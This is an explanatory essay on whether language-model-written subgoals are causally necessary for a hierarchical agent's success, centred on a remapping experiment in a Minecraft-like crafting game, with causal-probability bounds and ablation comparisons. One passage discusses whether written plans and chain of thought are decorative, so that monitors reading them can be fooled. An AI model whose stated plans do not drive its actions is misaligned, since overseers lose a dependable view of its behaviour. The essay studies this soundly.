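# Do subgoals written by a language model cause an agent's success? Testing by remapping the item names in its plans

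## What does it mean for an agent to need its subgoals?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and takes an action, until it completes a task or runs out of steps. The environment may be a game, a web browser, a code repository or a room with a robot in it. Long tasks are hard because an agent can take dozens of actions before it gets any sign of whether they were right. One remedy is to divide the task into subgoals, which are intermediate states the agent has to reach on the way, such as holding six birch planks in a crafting game. Researchers now often use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write the subgoals, because these models contain a good deal of knowledge about which steps must come before others.

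An agent can succeed with its subgoals without depending on them. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) swapped the item names in an agent's subgoals for wrong ones to test how far correct subgoals are "causally necessary" for its success. "Causally necessary" can mean several things, and an agent may need its subgoals in one sense but not in another.

### Managers and employees

Lu and colleagues use TextCraft, a text-only game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers raw materials and combines them by recipe. Suppose the task is to make a birch trapdoor. The recipe uses six birch planks, one birch log makes four planks, and logs come straight from the environment. So the player fetches two logs, turns both into planks and crafts the trapdoor. For this task the language model's method gave three subgoals: hold one birch log, then six birch planks, then one birch trapdoor.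 (One log is too few for six planks, so an agent working from this list has to pick up a second log without any prompting.)

A hierarchical agent has two parts, called the manager and the employee. In SCOPE, both are small neural networks. The manager takes in the current state and the task and proposes a subgoal, and the employee takes actions to reach it. A function called the completion check tests whether the current state satisfies the subgoal. Once the state passes this check or the employee reaches a step limit, the manager proposes the next subgoal.

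People also decide on several timescales at once. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical agents, gives the example of someone who moves muscles every few milliseconds while also choosing lunch and planning the next step in a career. It adds that a hierarchy helps only if its divisions suit the problem. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves an agent a lot of learning, but it doesn't help with a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle.

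### Three roles for a plan

What it means for an agent to depend on a language model's plan varies with how the plan reaches the agent.

In SCOPE, the plan supplies training labels. The language model is used only once, before training starts. Lu and colleagues gave it 50 recorded games and asked for a program that would split any recording into segments, each ending at a subgoal. The manager network then learns to propose such subgoals, and the employee network learns to reach them. When the finished agent plays, its subgoals come from the trained manager. The language model's subgoals can affect play only through what the two networks learned, so asking whether the agent needs them means asking how it would play if it had been trained on different subgoals.

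In other systems, a language model instructs an agent while the agent runs. Lu and colleagues describe a 2022 robot system in which the language model issues commands like "put the Coke on the counter" and a lower-level controller opens and closes the gripper. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the language model likewise generates the next goal in words from the history of states and goals, and a separate agent picks its action from the current state and that goal. Some of these systems plan every subgoal in advance, while others generate them one at a time as feedback comes in. In both cases, an experimenter can alter a subgoal after the language model writes it and before the agent receives it, without changing the agent.

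A language-model agent can also write a plan for its own later use. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) describes the usual pattern. The agent writes its plan near the start of a task, and the plan stays in its context, the running record that the model reads before each action. A growing list of observations, actions and tool outputs follows it. The same model writes and reads the plan, and the task description stays in its context throughout.

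### Why a sensible plan may do nothing

The agent doesn't have to use what it wrote in that last arrangement, and the same is true when a separate planner gives its plan to a general-purpose language-model agent. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that such an agent still chooses one action at a time, with the plan in its context but no mechanism to enforce it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call a programming agent's plan "only advisory".

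The agent then has at least two other things to base its actions on. One is the task itself. An agent that holds eight birch planks, with the trapdoor recipe in view and "craft birch trapdoor" at the top of its context, hardly needs a subgoal to pick the next action. Mehta and Datta similarly argue that, for plans in general, a correct action may follow from the latest observation instead of the old plan.

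An agent may also succeed out of habit from training. Programming agents are often told to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. A model that has seen thousands of repairs may work in roughly that order whatever its instructions, and Liu and colleagues describe agents without a plan as falling back on workflows they absorbed in training. Memorised answers and luck can also produce a success, as Oota and colleagues note, and the final score looks the same in every case.

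A match between an agent's plan and its behaviour is weak evidence that the agent needs the plan. The more sensible the plan, the weaker the evidence, because a competent agent would have done much the same without it.

This matters to anyone who hopes to understand an agent by reading its plans. Klissarov and colleagues compare the forces at a robot's joints, which mean little to an observer, with subgoals like "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person can follow and correct. But reading subgoals is a dependable way to predict an agent only if its behaviour depends on them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) states this condition for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It says that a monitor that reads this text is informative only if the text causally shapes the output. Taken literally, that is a little too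 strong. A plan that has no effect on behaviour could still predict it if both have a common cause, just as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it because air pressure drives both. But the prediction fails as soon as the plan and the behaviour no longer match, which is probably when an overseer most needs it, and editing such a plan would not correct the behaviour.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes written reasoning that is part of the computation from reasoning that rationalises an answer afterwards. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses pipelines built so that the answer must depend on an external written trace. A hierarchical agent appears from its design to be such a system, because a manager gives an employee its orders as subgoals. This is partly why hierarchical agents are attractive for testing whether plans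 matter.

### Changing a plan instead of watching it

We cannot tell whether agents depend on their plans just by watching them work. Agents tend to write good plans and succeed on easy tasks, so differences in task difficulty would make good plans and success correlate even if no agent ever used its plan.

An experimenter can test whether the plan matters by setting it directly and seeing what follows, just as someone could move the barometer's needle by hand and find that the weather does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change an intervention and describes it as "surgical". The experimenter alone must fix the thing under test, replacing its usual causes. The choice of setting must not correlate with anything else that affects the outcome, and the change may affect the outcome only through the thing under test.

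That last condition is the easiest to break. If a doctor gives a patient a useless drug and the patient recovers because of the reassurance, the doctor's act caused the recovery, but not through the drug. Similarly, deleting a plan from an agent's context also makes the context shorter. If the change in length alone altered the agent's behaviour, the experimenter would mistake that for an effect of the plan.

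### Contributing, necessary, sufficient

If an intervention changes how often the agent succeeds, one might draw different claims from that result. Saying that the agent "needs" its plan, in the ordinary sense of the word, does not distinguish between them.

The weakest claim is that the plan contributes to success. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie explains contribution with the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The experts mean that the short circuit, the inflammable material nearby and the lack of a good sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one, and it was not sufficient on its own. A plan contributes in the same sense when it belongs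 to a set of conditions that together produce success and would not be enough without the plan. The other conditions might include an employee that knows how to craft, a supply of logs and enough steps.

Necessity is a stronger claim. Correct subgoals are causally necessary for a success if the agent would have failed without them, everything else being equal. A plan is sufficient if success follows once the agent has it. For example, mains power is necessary for a lamp to light, but it is not sufficient if the bulb is dead. Cutting the power is sufficient to put the lamp out, but it isn't necessary, because the bulb could burn out instead. Plans are rarely sufficient on their own. An agent that keeps trying to collect planks from the environment, when it has to craft them from logs, will fail even with a perfect list of subgoals.

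A cause can also produce an effect without being necessary for it. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives an example in which Billy and Suzy both have a grievance against a neighbour. Billy says he will throw a rock through the neighbour's window, so Suzy stays at home to establish an alibi. Billy's rock breaks the window, but without his grievance Suzy would have thrown one herself. An agent with strong habits from training may have a similar backup. Its plan guides every step, but if someone deletes the plan, the habits take over and the agent still succeeds. An experimenter who saw only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the plan did not guide the agent in the runs where it had one.

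A second example from the same entry is a lamp with two bulbs and a switch that sends power to either the left bulb or the right one. Flipping the switch changes which bulb lights up but not whether the room is lit. Many plans may work like that switch. One plan for the trapdoor has the agent fetch both logs at once, and another has it fetch a log, make planks and go back for more. The plan determines what the agent does, but the agent gets the trapdoor either way. Whether the agent's behaviour depends on the plan must therefore be measured separately from whether its success does, and the first is what matters to someone who reads plans to predict behaviour.

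### Necessary compared with what, and for whom?

Under the definition of necessity, whether an agent needs its correct subgoals depends on what would have happened without them. The definition does not specify what replaces them, and the answer can depend on the replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which changing only the alternative changes whether a causal claim seems right. If a man who smoked a pack a day got lung cancer, it seems right to say that smoking a pack a day rather than not smoking caused it, but wrong to say that smoking a pack a day rather than two packs caused it.

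Suppose a visitor reaches the railway station by following a local's directions. Whether she needed them depends on the alternative. She needed them compared with wrong directions, which would have led her towards the harbour and made her miss her train. She may not have needed them compared with no directions, since she might have found the station from the street signs. She didn't need them compared with directions by another street, which would have worked just as well.

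The trapdoor has the same alternatives. Instead of "hold six birch planks", the agent could receive no subgoal and pursue the trapdoor directly. It could receive "hold six oak planks" and spend its steps on the wrong wood. Or it could receive a different correct list, such as the one Lu and colleagues wrote by hand: four planks and a spare log, then eight planks, then the trapdoor. "The agent needs its subgoals" is a different claim in each comparison, and an experiment that makes one comparison gives little evidence about the others without further argument.

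Whether subgoals are necessary also depends on the agent. An experienced cook can make an omelette without a recipe, but a beginner may not manage it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the effect of changing one thing can depend on everything else that bears on the outcome, so a claim about the effect has to be relative to those background circumstances. For an agent, these include what it learned in training and what it can observe. Klissarov and colleagues recall the basic theoretical result that the best possible way of acting can always be expressed in single actions, without subgoals. So no task of this kind requires subgoals of every conceivable agent, but some agents need them because of their design. SCOPE's employee receives the inventory, the available recipes and the current subgoal, but not the final item that the task calls for. Unless the recipes reveal the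 target, subgoals are its only source of information about what to make. A language-model agent with the task description in its context depends much less on subgoals for that information.

Even "no subgoals" can mean two things for an agent like SCOPE. An experimenter could withhold subgoals from the trained employee, which has learned to act on them and would then have no target. Or the experimenter could train a new agent from the start to pursue the final item directly. If the new agent did well, that would show that an agent can learn the game without subgoals, but the trained employee might still fail without them.

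## How does the remapping experiment work, and what did it find?

To test how much SCOPE depends on its subgoals, Lu and colleagues altered the subgoals in the training data, trained a new manager and a new employee on them, and measured how often the new pair completed its tasks. They also trained an agent with no subgoals. These are training-time interventions, which change what an agent learns from, whereas a run-time intervention changes the plan that a finished agent receives. A wrong subgoal can therefore do damage at several points before the agent is tested, and the success rates are hard to interpret without knowing those points.

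### The crafting game

In *ADaPT*, Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) built TextCraft from Minecraft's recipes. The player has three commands: "get" collects an item from the environment, "craft" turns ingredients into a product, and "inventory" lists what the player holds. The player can "get" any item that has no recipe, such as string or a birch log. The player earns a reward of 1 when the target item enters the inventory, and no reward before then.

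Each game opens with a list of every recipe that the target requires, plus up to ten distractors, which are related recipes that the player can ignore. The list doesn't show which items the player can collect directly, so the player has to infer that from which items have no recipe. In one of Lu and colleagues' sample games, the target is red wool and the list has 16 recipes. The player needs one for white wool, one for red dye and one that combines the two. The list has four recipes for the dye, starting from a poppy, a rose bush, a red tulip or a beetroot, and others for a crossbow, a loom and a white bed.

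*AgentGym* (2024), a collection of environments for language-model agents, counts 544 target items in TextCraft, with tasks of one to four crafting steps. Tasks get harder with depth, the number of layers of crafting between raw materials and target. A birch trapdoor has depth 2 because the player crafts planks and then makes the trapdoor from them. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) found that the top models of its time largely solved tasks of depth 1, while depth 4 was nearly impossible. The 200 test tasks that Prasad and colleagues chose have depths of 2 to 4, and most have depth 3.

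### From recordings to subgoals

An untrained agent that tries commands at random would rarely earn the reward, so Lu and colleagues started from recordings of play, which they generated with a program. For each of the 500,000 recordings, the program built the target's tree of recipes, worked out the best sequence of commands and mixed in random commands at a rate of 10 per cent to imitate human players' mistakes. In the trapdoor recording, for example, the first command is to make birch slabs from planks that the player doesn't have, so the inventory stays empty. The researchers set aside 1,000 recordings for validation (checks during development) and another 1,000 for testing.

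The recordings contain actions but no subgoals, so Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to work out how to divide them. Their prompt required fewer subgoals than steps, with each subgoal written as a state of the inventory and the final item as the last subgoal. GPT-5 listed subgoals for the sample recordings, and the researchers then asked it to turn its method into a Python function.

The function reads the recipes off the "craft" commands in a recording. It starts from the target and works backwards: one trapdoor takes one round of crafting, that round uses six birch planks, and the planks come from birch logs. It then sorts the items so that every ingredient comes before whatever it goes into. (For the trapdoor, the arithmetic in the function actually gives two logs, because it rounds up the number of times the player has to craft planks. The single log in the list that Lu and colleagues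 print comes from GPT-5's reply before it wrote the function.)

In a separate conversation, GPT-5 wrote a second function, the completion check. It returns 1 if the player's inventory holds at least the required number of every item in the subgoal, and 0 otherwise. Eight birch planks satisfy "six birch planks", but four do not. The function matches items by name, so eight oak planks also fail. GPT-5 listed subgoals again in this conversation. Although the task and recording were the same as before, its new list for the trapdoor left out the log and began with the six planks.

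From then on, the two functions run as ordinary code, without a language model. *Sub-goal Distillation* describes a similar design, in which a large language model labels demonstrations with subgoals, and a planner and an executor built on a 770-million-parameter model learn from the labels and then work without the large model. In SCOPE, the language model writes the labelling program instead of the labels. A single function therefore produces every subgoal in the training data, so an experimenter can affect everything the agent learns about subgoals by changing that function's output.

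### How the two networks learn

SCOPE's manager and employee are both LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time. Each first imitates the recordings and then practises by trial and error. SCOPE has 11.04 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lu and colleagues compare it with an agent that runs on GPT-3.5, which they say has 175 billion parameters, about 16,000 times as many.

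The employee learns by imitation, predicting the next command in a recording. For example, when the inventory holds two birch logs and the subgoal is "six birch planks", the recorded player crafts planks from a log, so the employee learns to do the same.

The employee then practises by issuing its own commands, and it earns a reward when the completion check returns 1 for the current subgoal. Its commands no longer need to resemble the recorded ones, and the final item affects this reward only when it is the current subgoal.

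The manager starts by imitating sequences of subgoals: it learns to propose the one that comes next in the labelled recording.

Its practice takes place inside a world model, which is a learned stand-in for the game. There the manager's game advances only if the employee meets the subgoal. What counts as success for the manager is the final item. Lu and colleagues collect the attempts that end with the final item in the inventory and train the manager to repeat the subgoals it proposed in them, by minimising

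$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_s|}\sum_k w_k \log \pi_\phi(\tilde{g}_k \mid s_k, g_k, I_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_s$ is the set of moments in successful attempts when the manager proposed a subgoal. The term $\pi_\phi(\tilde{g}_k \mid s_k, g_k, I_k)$ is the probability that a manager with parameters $\phi$ proposes the subgoal $\tilde{g}_k$ in state $s_k$, when the final item is $g_k$ and the recipes are $I_k$. The weights $w_k$ are larger for attempts that needed fewer subgoals. Minimising the expression makes the subgoals from short, successful attempts more probable. If a batch contains no successful attempts, the manager's parameters do not change.

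During practice, the manager can move away from the subgoals it imitated. It gets no credit for proposing a subgoal the employee can't achieve, so over many attempts it shifts towards subgoals that this particular employee can reach. Its final subgoals are therefore derived from GPT-5's method but may not match it.

In the sample game, the finished manager and employee make red wool. The manager first proposed one red dye. The employee collected two pieces of string, which the dye doesn't require, then a beetroot, and made the dye from the beetroot. The manager's next subgoal was to hold one red dye and one white wool, so the employee collected eight more pieces of string (four would have been enough) and made the white wool. The manager then proposed one red wool, and the employee combined the dye and the white wool. Small errors like collecting extra string are common, and many are harmless.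 According to Lu and colleagues, the employee fails most often when earlier errors have left it with an inventory unlike any in its training, such as one with many irrelevant items.

### How well the agent plays with correct subgoals

SCOPE's ultimate success, the share of episodes in which it made the target item, was 0.56. Lu and colleagues report 0.52 for ADaPT, the agent that Prasad and colleagues introduced along with the TextCraft game. ADaPT has one language-model component attempt a task and uses another to split it into subtasks only after a failure. SCOPE took 3.0 seconds per game on average, against 164.4 for ADaPT on GPT-3.5. Outperforming ADaPT is only modest evidence of skill at TextCraft, because *THREAD* (2024) had already reached 93.5 per cent with GPT-3.5, against 52.5 for ADaPT. This doesn't affect the remapping experiment, which compares versions of SCOPE with one another.

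Before they gave the agent any wrong subgoals, Lu and colleagues varied how much information the correct ones contained. In one version, they replaced GPT-5's function with their own rule, which makes each subgoal the player's entire inventory just after crafting an item. The trapdoor's last subgoal, for example, is two trapdoors and the two leftover planks. This agent reached 0.58. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap of two percentage points between their subgoals and GPT-5's to GPT-5's being "far less interpretable". This explanation seems doubtful, because "one log, six planks, one trapdoor" is at least as easy to follow as a list that includes the leftovers, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

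In another version they deleted the quantities, so "six birch planks" became "birch planks", and they relaxed the completion check so that a single plank was enough. They plot the result but don't give the number in the text. They describe a clear decline in success from the agent with standard subgoals, to this version, to the agent with no subgoals.

That last agent had the same architecture as the employee and went through the same imitation and practice. The only difference was that it always received the final item instead of a subgoal. Its success rate was 0.28, half of SCOPE's. Since it learned from recordings of nearly perfect play, this is a fair measure of how well a small network does in TextCraft when the task isn't divided for it.

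In an experiment they discuss less, Lu and colleagues took an employee trained on the hand-made subgoals and replaced its manager with a fixed list of subgoals from a successful recording. Every subgoal was correct and achievable, and a perfect employee could have completed the list. The success rate was 0.24, slightly below that of the agent with no subgoals. The same kind of employee reached 0.58 with a trained manager. The employee often misses steps, and a fixed list can't change to account for that.

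Correct subgoals are therefore far from sufficient in SCOPE, and much of its success comes from a manager that has learned what its employee can do. Prasad and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5 in the same game. It completed 19 per cent of the tasks when it acted step by step without a separate planner, 27 per cent when it followed a plan fixed in advance, and 52 per cent with ADaPT, which divides a task further only where the agent gets stuck.

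Missed subgoals sharply reduce ultimate success because the agent usually needs to reach several in a row. If it reaches each of five subgoals with probability 0.9, it completes all five 59 per cent of the time. At 0.8, it completes them 33 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues saw this pattern when they paired the manager with partly trained employees. As subgoal success rose, ultimate success rose at an increasing rate.

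### Changing the names

In the remapping experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced a proportion p of the item names in the subgoals with other item names chosen at random. They tested p = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At p = 0 the agent is ordinary SCOPE, and at p = 1 every name is wrong. They drew the replacements once and kept them fixed through training and testing, so the errors did not change from game to game.

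The remapping changes only the output of the function that divides recordings into subgoals. The recorded commands, the recipes, the behaviour of the game and the item that the agent has to make stay the same. The completion check also stays the same, which matters because it now tests the inventory for the wrong item.

In the trapdoor example, if the draw turns "birch planks" into "string" and leaves the other two names unchanged, the list becomes one birch log, six string and one birch trapdoor.

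On the simplest reading of the procedure, remapping changes the subgoals attached to the recorded commands but leaves the commands as they were. The recorded player still turns two logs into eight planks, but the subgoal for those commands is now "six string". An employee that imitates this learns to make planks when the manager's subgoal is string. If "string" always stood for planks, it would work as a code word, and the pair could play as well as before.

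Practice undoes the code that the employee learned by imitation. When the employee makes its eight planks, the check returns 0 because there is no string in the inventory. If it issues the command "get 6 string" instead, the check returns 1 and it earns the reward. The reward therefore pushes the employee towards collecting string, which is useless for a trapdoor. String was a lucky draw because anyone can collect it. If the draw had produced an item that needs crafting, and the recipe had been missing from this game's list, the employee might have had no way to earn the reward.

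The manager imitates the altered list and learns to propose a log, then string, then a trapdoor. When it practises in the world model, either response from the employee causes a problem. If the employee still treats "string" as a code word and makes planks, the subgoal counts as unmet and the manager's game does not advance. If the employee collects string, the game advances, but the player reaches the last subgoal with a log, six pieces of string and no planks. The employee must then fetch another log, make planks twice and craft the trapdoor, all under the subgoal "one birch trapdoor", which covered only the final command in the recording.

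The manager could in principle learn to skip the string or to ask for planks by their real name. But it learns mainly from successful attempts, and it has few of them with subgoals like these, so it gets little of the practice that lets an ordinary manager work around a weak employee.

Lu and colleagues do not say whether the remapping is one-to-one. If it is, each label keeps a single meaning throughout the training data, so "string" can stand for birch planks only if real string has been given another name. If it isn't, "string" could mean planks in the trapdoor recording and string in the crossbow recording, and even the imitation stage would train on inconsistent labels. Lu and colleagues also call p both a ratio of names and a probability, and they do not specify which items could serve as replacements. The choice of replacements matters because swapping birch planks with oak planks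 leaves much more of the plan intact than swapping planks with red dye.

### What happened to success

Success fell sharply at the lowest remapping rate Lu and colleagues tried. With a quarter of the names replaced, the agent reached 29% of its subgoals and completed 9% of its tasks. Both rates kept falling as more names were replaced, reaching 5% and 2% with every name replaced. The table compares these results with those of the other versions.

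| Version of the agent | Subgoal success | Ultimate success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made subgoals | not stated | 0.58 |
| GPT-5's subgoals, unchanged (p = 0) | plotted only | 0.56 |
| GPT-5's subgoals without quantities | not stated | plotted only, between 0.56 and 0.28 |
| No subgoals | does not apply | 0.28 |
| Fixed list of hand-made subgoals, no manager | not stated | 0.24 |
| A quarter of names replaced (p = 0.25) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
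| Half of names replaced (p = 0.5) | plotted only, between 0.29 and 0.05 | plotted only, between 0.09 and 0.02 |
| All names replaced (p = 1) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Lu and colleagues write that the fall in success "confirms that SCOPE relies critically on subgoals being causally aligned" with the environment. By "aligned" they mean that the items in the subgoals match the items the task requires, not that an AI system shares human values. The training clearly did depend on the names in some way, since the researchers changed only the names and success fell by more than four-fifths at the first step. That doesn't establish whether correct subgoals are necessary, or what exactly the wrong names disrupted.

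Lu and colleagues also compare the agent at p = 0.25 with the one that had no subgoals. The agent at p = 0.25 completed 9% of its tasks, against 28% for the agent without subgoals, even though three-quarters of the names in its subgoals were still right. They infer that misaligned subgoals are worse than unhelpful and can "actively mislead the agent". This is a claim of misdirection, the harm that a wrong plan does beyond the loss of a right one. On their figures, removing the subgoals lowers the success rate by 28 percentage points, and supplying subgoals with a quarter of the names wrong lowers it by a further 19.

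Lu and colleagues' last claim is that losing alignment harms the agent's performance, while losing specificity does little harm. The results support that ranking, because every remapped agent did worse than every agent whose subgoals were merely vague or absent. The claim that losing specificity does little harm is harder to defend, because it rests on the two-point gap between the hand-made subgoals and GPT-5's, and those two lists differ more in what they count than in how precise they are. Deleting the quantities is a cleaner test of specificity, and by Lu and colleagues' own description it produced a clear decline. They also treat the agent with no subgoals as the extreme case of vagueness, and that agent succeeded half as often as SCOPE.

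Lu and colleagues don't say whether remapping could also change the name of the final item, and the comparison between 0.09 and 0.28 depends on this. The agent without subgoals always receives that name, while SCOPE's employee receives it only as part of a subgoal, usually the last one. At p = 1 Lu and colleagues describe all item names as remapped, which taken literally includes the targets. In that case "one birch trapdoor" might have become "one lantern", and the employee would never have been instructed to make a trapdoor. A success rate of 0.02 would then be unsurprising. If they spared the targets, every plan still ended with a correct instruction, and the same 0.02 would mean that the wrong steps before it were enough to make the agent fail almost every time.

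## Does failure under wrong subgoals show that correct ones were necessary?

SCOPE needs correct subgoals only if it fails without them. Lu and colleagues treat its collapse under remapping as evidence of this need, but remapping also puts wrong subgoals in their place, which the agent trains on and pursues. The agent may fail because nothing directs it to birch planks or because it spends its steps on string, and the success rate looks the same either way.

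### Splitting the fall in two

The agent that Lu and colleagues trained without subgoals allows a rough separation of the two effects. Success falls by 0.54 in all, from 0.56 with correct subgoals to 0.02 with every name replaced:

$$0.54 = (0.56 - 0.28) + (0.28 - 0.02) = 0.28 + 0.26$$

The 0.28 is the drop in success from having no subgoals, and the 0.26 is the further drop from having wrong ones, which is misdirection. By this count, almost half of the collapse is not evidence that the agent needed correct subgoals. With a quarter of the names replaced, the same subtraction gives 0.19 for misdirection. The true figure is probably larger, because three-quarters of the names were still right and the agent can hardly have lost everything that correct subgoals provide.

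In the subtraction, 0.28 stands for the success rate that SCOPE would have without subgoals, but that score comes from a separately trained agent. The difference is useful for deciding whether to train an agent with subgoals.

The score does not show how SCOPE's trained employee would do without its subgoals. In training, it met "one birch trapdoor" mainly as a last step, with the planks already in its inventory, so it might rarely succeed if it started with an empty inventory and only that instruction. Suppose it completed 5% of its tasks that way and 2% with wrong subgoals. Then the missing subgoals would account for 51 percentage points of the fall and misdirection for only 3. Lu and colleagues did not test the trained employee in either condition, so the real split is unknown.

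### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed necessity as a probability. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

Here $X$ is true when the agent has correct subgoals, and $Y$ is true when it completes the task. $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome the same episode would have had if $X$ had been false. So PN is the fraction of the games SCOPE won with correct subgoals that it would have lost without them.

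Success rates do not determine this share, because nobody can watch the same episode unfold both ways. But if experimenters assign the conditions at random, so that nothing else links the subgoals to the outcome, the two success rates confine PN to a range:

$$\frac{\max[0,\ P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \ \le\ PN\ \le\ \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\ 1 - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

If, out of the same 100 games, SCOPE wins 56 and the agent without subgoals wins 28, PN could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1. It is 0.50 if SCOPE also wins all 28 games that the agent without subgoals wins, because only the other 28 of its successes needed subgoals. It is 1 if the agent without subgoals wins only games that SCOPE loses, because then all 56 of SCOPE's successes needed subgoals. The table gives the range for each alternative to correct subgoals, taking the reported rates as exact.

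| Alternative to correct subgoals | Success rate | PN at least | PN at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A quarter of names replaced | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1 |
| All names replaced | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1 |

When the lower bound is above zero, it equals 1 − 1/r, where r is the success rate with SCOPE's subgoals divided by the success rate with the alternative. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often assigned legal responsibility for a harm when exposure more than doubles its risk, which puts PN above 0.5. SCOPE's subgoals meet that standard when compared with full remapping, where r is 28, but fall just short when compared with no subgoals, where r is exactly 2.

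The upper bound is 1 in every row because the two success rates never add up to more than 1. SCOPE loses 44 games in 100, so all 28 wins of the agent without subgoals could fall in games that SCOPE loses. Stronger agents whose success rates added up to more than 1 would have to win some of the same games, which would lower the upper bound. For example, success rates of 0.90 and 0.45 have the same ratio, but they would put PN between 0.50 and 0.61.

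Knowing more about the tasks would also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens Tian and Pearl's bounds using partial knowledge of the causal structure. For SCOPE, even separate success rates for easy and hard tasks could narrow the range. Suppose half of the tasks were easy, with success rates of 0.80 for SCOPE and 0.50 for the agent without subgoals, and half were hard, with rates of 0.32 and 0.06. The averages are still 0.56 and 0.28, but the two agents' successes must overlap on at least 30% of the easy tasks, so the upper bound drops from 1 to 0.73.

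The lower bound rises from 0.50 to 0.96 down the table, although the agent with correct subgoals is the same in every row. Tian and Pearl's definition has only two states, the cause and its absence. With only two states, wrong subgoals that drove success to zero would make the lower bound 1 for any agent, including one that would have won every game with no subgoals. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds to causes with more than two values, which suits a comparison between correct, missing and remapped subgoals.

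### Tasks on which subgoals do harm

PN equals its lower bound if correct subgoals never turn a success into a failure. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. If it held here, SCOPE would win every game that the agent without subgoals wins, and exactly half of SCOPE's successes would have needed subgoals.

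Monotonicity probably doesn't hold strictly. Lu and colleagues report that the manager sometimes proposes subgoals that are impossible with the available recipes or don't help make the final item, and an agent without subgoals might well win some of those games. If the two agents' wins were independent, the agent without subgoals would win 28% of the games that SCOPE wins, and PN would be 0.72. Their wins probably overlap more than that because some tasks are easier for both agents, which would put PN between 0.50 and 0.72.

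Plans and written reasoning worsen other agents' performance on some tasks. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent does a calculation wrong in its written reasoning and never calls the code tool. Without explicit reasoning, the agent calls the tool. Some programming agents solve certain tasks only when they have no plan.

Experimenters can learn more by running both versions on the same tasks and counting the tasks that both solve. *OntoPlan* (2026) reports such a count for a robot-planning system tested on 150 tasks. The full system solved 133. Without its planning tool, the system failed on 87 of those 133 and solved one task that the full system did not. So about 65% of the full system's successes depended on the planning tool, which is almost exactly the lower bound calculated from the success rates alone.

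The same system also had a tool for looking up facts about the scene. The full system solved 13 tasks that the version without this tool did not, and failed 10 that the other version solved. The overall success rates differ by only two percentage points, which gives a lower bound of 0.02, but the 13 tasks that only the full system solved are 0.10 of the 133 total. Luck may explain many of the differences on individual tasks, since an agent can win a game on one run and lose it on the next.

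### Missing information and false information

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have the same problem. To find out how much a component matters for a task, they "ablate" it by replacing its output with another value, then measure how much worse the network does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from the replacement. Deletion removes information that the original value carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one, or in a way that it never treated any input in training.

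Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, and its cross-entropy loss would be about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite.

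Li and Janson reduce spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. This constant carries no information about the particular input, so if another equally uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 17.7% as much damage as a value from another random sentence and 11.1% as much as zero, so most of the importance attributed to components using those two replacements was spoofing.

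A value from another sentence resembles a remapped subgoal because both could be right somewhere else. "Six string", for example, might be a sensible step towards a different item. The comparison is looser for training, because Li and Janson keep the rest of the network fixed, whereas Lu and colleagues train a new manager and employee on the wrong names. Those networks can adapt to the names during training, but they can also learn the wrong behaviour from them.

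Leaving a value blank doesn't always avoid spoofing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether parts of language models are necessary by setting their outputs to zero, but it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary choice and repeats the tests with an average value. An empty plan can pose the same problem for an agent that has always had one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, trained a robot model that writes a plan at the start of each episode. When they replaced the trained model's plan with an empty or contradictory one, success fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. The contradictory plan therefore lowered success by at most five points more than the empty one, so misdirection was a much smaller part of the damage than in SCOPE. The model still received an instruction that stated the whole task, but it had seen a plan with every demonstration in training, so the empty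 plan may have disrupted it by being unfamiliar.

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) describes how to train one robot model to act both with and without reasoning, by dropping a random number of the reasoning steps, sometimes all of them, during training. An experimenter can then remove the reasoning without training a second system or giving the model a kind of input it has never seen.

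### A driving model that does better without its reasoning

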